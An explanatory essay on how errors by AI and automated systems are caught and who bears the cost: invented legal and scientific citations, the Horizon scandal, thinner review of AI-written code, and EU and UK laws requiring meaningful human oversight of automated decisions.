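Unlike lawyers, people who represent themselves have no licence to lose, and many use a chatbot because they cannot afford legal help. An easy way to look up a case would help them more than a larger fine. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free lookup tool, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, that matches citations against a collection of more than 18 million.

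Several courts have reduced the incentive to hide a mistake. In one case that Vaquill describes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming. In another, an Oregon court treated it as a cover-up when lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supposedly supported.

Courts differ on whether lawyers need a new rule. The UNC Law Library reports that one American state now requires people filing documents to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The federal appeals court that imposed the $2,500 fine, where lawyers already have a duty to check, considered a certification rule for AI and rejected it. The European Court of Human Rights went further in one case and banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes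 (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

Courts mostly catch the errors that are easiest to prove. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. Misdescriptions may be much more common in briefs than in this analysis, because someone has to read the case to find one. Hicks adds that even strong models sometimes write concessions that the client didn't need to make. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice these.

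### When the computer's record is the evidence

A computer's internal records are much harder to test than a case, which anybody can look up. From the mid-1980s, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

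At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible, and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in the software could make it show shortfalls that did not exist, and in 2024 Parliament overturned convictions in bulk.

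A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption by showing that Horizon had gone wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of its faults, so defendants were the least able to check. The presumption was not the only cause of the convictions, since the Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew and some defendants pleaded guilty under pressure. But a rule requiring the Post Office to show that Horizon was reliable would at least have made the side with the records do the checking. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption.

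In the United States, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a human expert's testimony to rest on reliable methods. A party who submits a machine's conclusion without an expert may be able to avoid that test. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the machine's output.

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead of the broader "machine-generated evidence". Critics feared the rule would encourage parties to leave out the human expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth replied that the existing rules already allow this.

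The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings on proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 and received more than 70 written comments, according to its agenda (2026). In May 2026 it decided not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that any version is now more than three years from taking effect. The legal website Lexvisio (2026) reports that the committee scheduled a small conference with technical experts for 15 October 2026.

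### Invented references in accepted papers

Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who has studied AI for 15 years, used an AI app to polish one of his own papers, and the app inserted a reference to a study that did not exist. Topaz told CBS News that the reference got through several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). He then led an audit of other people's papers, and *The Lancet* published the results in 2026.

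His team searched for the titles of 97.1 million references in four large databases and classed a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate was about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. The rate rose to 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, although the team does not rule out other causes, such as companies that sell fake papers.

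Computer scientists who study AI have made the same mistake. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed 100 invented references that GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, found in papers accepted by the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found a similar problem at language technology conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its regional chapters.

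| Papers | Number checked | Papers with an invented reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
| ACL conferences, 2024 and 2025 | 17,842 | About 300 | 1.7% |
| Biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 2.47 million | 2,810 | 0.1% |

The shares are not closely comparable, because the biomedical audit includes a long period before chatbots were common and the teams used different methods. Estimates of the total differ even more. Another team, whose audit is described in Science and Culture Today's *In Science Research, a Plague of Phony Citations Generated by AI* (2026), estimated that papers on four repositories contained 146,900 invented references in 2025 alone. Topaz's team found 4,046 in just over three years. Topaz's team covered only one of those repositories and calls its figure conservative, but the gap is so large that the two teams probably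 also counted differently.

Reviewers understandably miss these references, because the titles look plausible, the named researchers are often real, and reviewers are asked mainly to judge the research. If 1% of papers contain an invented reference and checking each paper's list takes 40 minutes, a reviewer would spend about 67 hours for every affected paper she found, and would get little credit for it. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that reviewing is weakly rewarded and that the supply of expert reviewers can't keep up with the growing number of submissions.

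Software can do the first part of this work with little human effort, but it raises many false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked papers on computing education and found 464 suspicious references. The researchers then checked these by hand and confirmed only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. They were deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may also have been invented. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, confirmed invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

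At the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake references. They had retracted or corrected the other 1.6%, but none of those actions dealt with the fake references, according to *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). The affected papers include 79 systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines.

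The repository arXiv, where researchers in physics, computing and other fields post papers, can now ban authors for a year if a submission contains references invented by AI. The threat of a ban gives authors a reason to check references before uploading, when they still know where each one came from. But it depends on somebody finding the fake references, and a ban can punish co-authors who never saw the chatbot's output.

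Newer models may make this check less important. An analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 found that the newest almost never invented sources, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The analysis had not been peer reviewed, and Topaz pointed out that many people still use older models. If the finding holds, most wrong references will be real papers that don't support the claim, and a title search can't catch those.

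### A false claim on its way into the news

A reporter who uses a chatbot for background usually hands her article to an editor, who can ask where a figure came from. The editor seldom sees the chatbot's answer, only what the reporter wrote from it. Editors usually ask more questions about a surprising number, a serious accusation or a legal risk. After publication, readers and the people in the story may complain, and the outlet can correct the article within hours.

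This arrangement fails when everyone assumes somebody else has done the editing. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to produce it for a company that supplies ready-made sections to newspapers, and the *Sun-Times* editors had not reviewed it. Readers found the mistake quickly because anyone who wanted one of the books could try to buy it. A plausible but wrong statistic, such as the 4% figure about chatbot users, can stay in print much longer.

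The best-known study of AI and news tested the answers chatbots give the public, not the articles newsrooms publish. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants about the news and rated about 3,000 answers on their accuracy and sourcing, and on whether they separated fact from opinion, added commentary or left out context.

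They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, though people often take the 45% to mean that AI gets the news wrong nearly half the time. Sourcing was the most common failing, at 31%, and included missing references and claims credited to an outlet that had not made them. An entirely true answer could therefore count towards the 45% if its references were missing.

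The questions also included an instruction to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible, which most people wouldn't include in a request. The raters worked for the organisations whose reporting was being summarised, so they were good at spotting distortions but had an interest in the result. In an earlier BBC test, published in February 2025, raters found significant problems in 51% of answers. That test used different questions and only BBC journalists, so the difference between the results is weak evidence of improvement. Newer versions have since replaced the assistants in both tests.

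The sourcing result is the most useful one for an editor. If nearly a third of answers have serious sourcing problems, a reporter should open the original before copying an attribution from a chatbot, even when the fact itself is right.

### A code change that nobody reads

Programmers usually submit new code as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. The whole exchange stays on record. If colleagues approve the change, someone merges it into the main program, and the team can revert (undo) it if it later causes trouble.

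*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
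|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because the company had more developers, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. On these figures, people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work by approving more without comment.

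He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. A merge rate measures what reviewers approve, so a team that approved everything without reading it would have a perfect rate. Because the reviewers had also changed, the flat rate is weak evidence about quality.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after somebody has found a problem. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the thinner review had let through many faults that crash a program immediately, these figures should have risen.

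The flat rates can't rule out slower damage, such as hidden security holes or code that is hard to maintain but never leads to a revert. Developers each made about 1.4 times as many reverts, but reverts fell as a share of their work because their total output grew faster. The flat rates also have less worrying explanations. Human reviewers may not have been catching many serious faults in the first place, or the AI reviewers may have caught them just as well. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, and He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

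The company was unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may have changed less. Evidence from elsewhere is broadly similar, though. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a typical gap of about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review.

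*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those from humans. He et al. also found that people left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on similar changes by the same author in the same month. Reviewers may therefore review AI-written code more closely when they get to it, even though the growing volume leaves them less time per line.

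Software teams have an advantage over the other professions because a programmer who finds a fault can write a test for it that runs on every later change. Lawyers who have learned from *Mata* still have to remember to look up each new case they cite.

### Who finds the error and who pays for it

| | How soon an error comes to light | Cost of a check | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Often weeks, if the other side looks | A minute to find a case, much longer to read it | The client and the other side, then the lawyer |
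| Journals | Months or never | Almost nothing for software to search for a title, hours for a person to read the sources | Later researchers and patients |
| Newsrooms | Hours or days if a reader notices, otherwise perhaps never | A few minutes to open a source or phone somebody | Readers and the people in the story, then the outlet |
| Software teams | Minutes for a crash, months or years for a hidden fault | Almost nothing to repeat a test, a colleague's time for a review | Users, the company and whoever maintains the code |

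Courts probably catch a larger share of invented sources than journals do, although lawyers are no better than scientists at doubting a fluent answer. In court, the opposing side has a reason to check citations, and a judge can act on what it finds. Journals have nobody in that position, because reviewers gain nothing by finding a fake reference and the patients it might harm never see the paper.

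Journals could still shift some of the work of checking to authors. An editor could run every submission through a citation checker and return the references it can't find to the author before any reviewer sees the paper. Judging by the computing education papers, most of those references would be real, and the author could usually confirm this in a minute by sending a link.

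## Laws that require a person to oversee the machine

Courts that punish lawyers over invented cases are mostly enforcing duties that lawyers had long before chatbots. Some newer laws create duties specifically for organisations that use automated systems. Suppose a city's AI system recommends refusing a claim for housing support, and a caseworker has to confirm or reject the recommendation. Depending on the country, the law may cover how the software company designs the system, what the caseworker must be able to do, and what the claimant can demand afterwards. Lawmakers usually call all of this "human oversight", whether the person monitors the system over time or approves individual decisions.

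### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Many of the duties in the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, as well as safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the rule on oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article lists five things that those people must be able to do:

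| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | She knows that it handles irregular incomes badly, and notices a sudden rise in refusals |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | She remembers that she may agree with a refusal just because the system suggested it |
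| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a risk score of 80 means an 80% chance of fraud or only a high ranking |
| (d) | Decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She grants the claim anyway |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops a batch of refusal letters without cutting off payments already due |

An inspector can check clauses (d) and (e) fairly easily by looking for an override function and a stop button. Clause (b), on awareness of automation bias, is much harder to check. A caseworker can be aware of the bias without resisting it, just as chatbot users can read a general warning and ignore it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for judging whether an overseer recognises automation bias or understands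 a system well enough to monitor it.

Article 14 is mainly a design rule that requires the provider to make oversight possible. A separate article requires the deployer to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee the system. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that those people must catch.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on a street camera to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person adds little if both make the same mistakes, and a close lookalike may well fool both, because the software selects faces that resemble the one on camera. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the rule for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate, and these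 are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

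A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, so a city that buys its housing software in 2026 and never changes it may have nearly four years. The European Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products where product safety law already gives equal or better protection.

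The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, the AI literacy requirement, which covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The EU justified the change by saying that the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

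The change may matter less than it seems, because AI literacy is hard to measure. But an employer can now comply by offering a course without checking whether it helped anyone catch a mistake.

### Decisions with no meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law.

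The word "solely" creates a loophole. A city could have a caseworker click "confirm" on every refusal and argue that a person made the decision. European regulators have responded that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture.

Since 5 February 2026, the UK version of the GDPR has defined a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. The reform that added this definition also made such decisions easier to use. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

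According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, a person reviewing an automated decision should consider the relevant facts herself. She should have the ability and authority to change the outcome, and enough training to understand the system's limitations. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in a claimant's details doesn't count as reviewing the decision.

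The guidance gives the example of an employer whose clocking-in system flags a worker for repeated lateness. If an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, a person has been meaningfully involved. There is no meaningful involvement if a bank's software sets someone's credit limit and staff look at the case only when the customer complains.

Spot checks don't meet the standard either, because the decisions that nobody looks at still have no human involvement.

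In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the standard of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The EU may also relax Article 22. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a proposal to turn it from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that automated decisions could become the default in hiring and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

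The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that national governments had agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### Whether people can do what the laws require

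Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that they all assume people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, and that nearly all the evidence contradicts this.

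Much of that evidence concerns automation bias. Police in London, for example, judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Other evidence concerns people who override the machine. In several parts of the United States, judges see a tool's score for the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. They often detain people whom the tool recommends releasing, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

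Frequent overrides don't show that oversight is working, although some regulators treat constant agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. A caseworker who reverses 5% of them at random will correct two or three mistakes but make 47 or 48 correct decisions wrong, raising the number of errors from 50 to about 95.

Green's second complaint is that these rules help governments justify using systems they should not use. Officials can praise an algorithm's accuracy when they introduce it, then point to the human reviewer when critics find errors. Austria's employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing jobseekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

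In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to the judge.

### The case for keeping a reviewer

Human review can be worth having even if it catches only some errors. Green acknowledges one fairly successful example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use a risk score to help them decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The staff could also draw on the report itself, which may have helped them notice when a score made no sense.

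The evidence about judges is harder to interpret than Green suggests. A judge who detains somebody despite a low score may be weighing a threat to a witness that the tool ignores. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how much risk a court should accept, so a higher detention rate doesn't by itself show that judges are wrong to override the tool. Their harsher treatment of Black defendants with the same score is much harder to defend.

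Green argues that governments should not let an algorithm decide alone, even if people usually make its decisions worse, because algorithms have errors and biases of their own and some decisions need attention to individual circumstances. If nobody trusts a tool without frequent overrides, he recommends improving or abandoning it.

A human reviewer also gives the claimant someone to appeal to. Green objects that appeals are slow, come after the harm, and depend on people knowing that they can complain. If a system wrongly refuses 300 people and one in ten appeals, even perfect reviewers will correct only 30 cases. But for those 30, an appeal is probably a better check than routine approval. The claimant can explain what the system got wrong and provide new evidence. Errors should also be more common among appeals than in the ordinary queue, which makes reviewers less likely to miss them.

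Defenders of these laws can also argue that the laws keep a person responsible for the machine's mistakes. That is a good argument only if the person had a real chance to prevent them.

### Responsibility without authority

In the 1980s David Woods, who studied how people work with computer advisers, described a double bind in which people are responsible for an outcome but have little practical authority over it. For example, a caseworker may have a legal right to override the system but only seven minutes for each claim, because she has 60 to get through in a seven-hour day. Her manager can blame her for not checking if she agrees with a bad refusal, and can ask why she ignored the system if she overrides it and is wrong.

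Workplace rules can make reviewers more likely to agree with the machine. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing the easiest way to finish the day's work. The British guidance partly addresses the problem by requiring that reviewers have real authority and training, but they also need time.

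The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator may take the blame for an automated system's accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The name refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief called the investigation sloppy and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and as Green points out, the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

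The officers made a serious mistake, since they could have looked for other evidence before arresting anyone, but blaming only them would leave the next officers with the same unreliable system. Personal penalties suit lawyers better because they can usually decide whether to use a chatbot and how long to spend checking its output, whereas caseworkers and detectives often have no control over either.

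### Checking the system instead of each decision

Green would make the agency's leaders justify the system before anyone uses it. They would have to show that it is accurate and fair, that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that people can oversee it. Researchers would first test how ordinary people work with the system, then how the agency's staff do. The agency would publish its justification, which the public or an elected body would have to approve. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use without the city council's approval.

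This would take time and money, and an elected council could still approve a bad system. But it would require evidence that oversight works, whereas most current rules assume that it does.

The EU already combines human oversight with checks on the system. The Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, makes the EU's AI Office responsible for testing some high-risk systems before they go on sale. Outside bodies do the testing on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them. This gives them some reason to be lenient, although the Commission assigns the work and can take it away. The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises, order access to its systems and appoint independent auditors.

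Some problems appear only after people start using a system. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that providers under the AI Office's exclusive supervision must report serious incidents directly to it. A regulator that receives reports from many places can notice a pattern in incidents that each look like bad luck or human error. A similar reporting system outside the Post Office might have exposed the faults in Horizon sooner, since each subpostmaster could see only the shortfalls at one branch.

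These checks find different failures from those that a caseworker is likely to notice:

| Check | Failures it can catch | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewing each decision | Mistakes that conflict with the file or with something the reviewer knows | Plausible mistakes, and bias that shows up only across many cases |
| An appeal | Wrong refusals where the claimant can supply the missing facts | Wrong approvals, and refusals that nobody challenges |
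| Testing before use | Common errors, and differences between groups of people | Rare cases, and problems that begin after an update |
| Incident reporting | Serious or repeated harm once the system is in use | Harm that nobody notices or connects with the system |
| Outside audit | Patterns in the records, and faults that a company has not disclosed | Unusual single cases, and anything that changes after the audit |

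Suppose the housing system wrongly refuses 12% of eligible migrants and 6% of other eligible claimants. A caseworker who sees a few such cases a week would struggle to notice the difference. An auditor who compares 1,000 eligible people from each group would find about 120 wrong refusals among the migrants and 60 among the others. But the auditor's report won't help a claimant whose payslip the system misread unless somebody reopens her case.

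Auditors can also test the caseworkers by planting wrong recommendations in their normal queue, as airports test baggage screeners with pictures of weapons. If a caseworker approves one, the auditors cancel it before it affects anyone. If the caseworkers caught only five out of 50, the city could give them more time per claim and run the test again.
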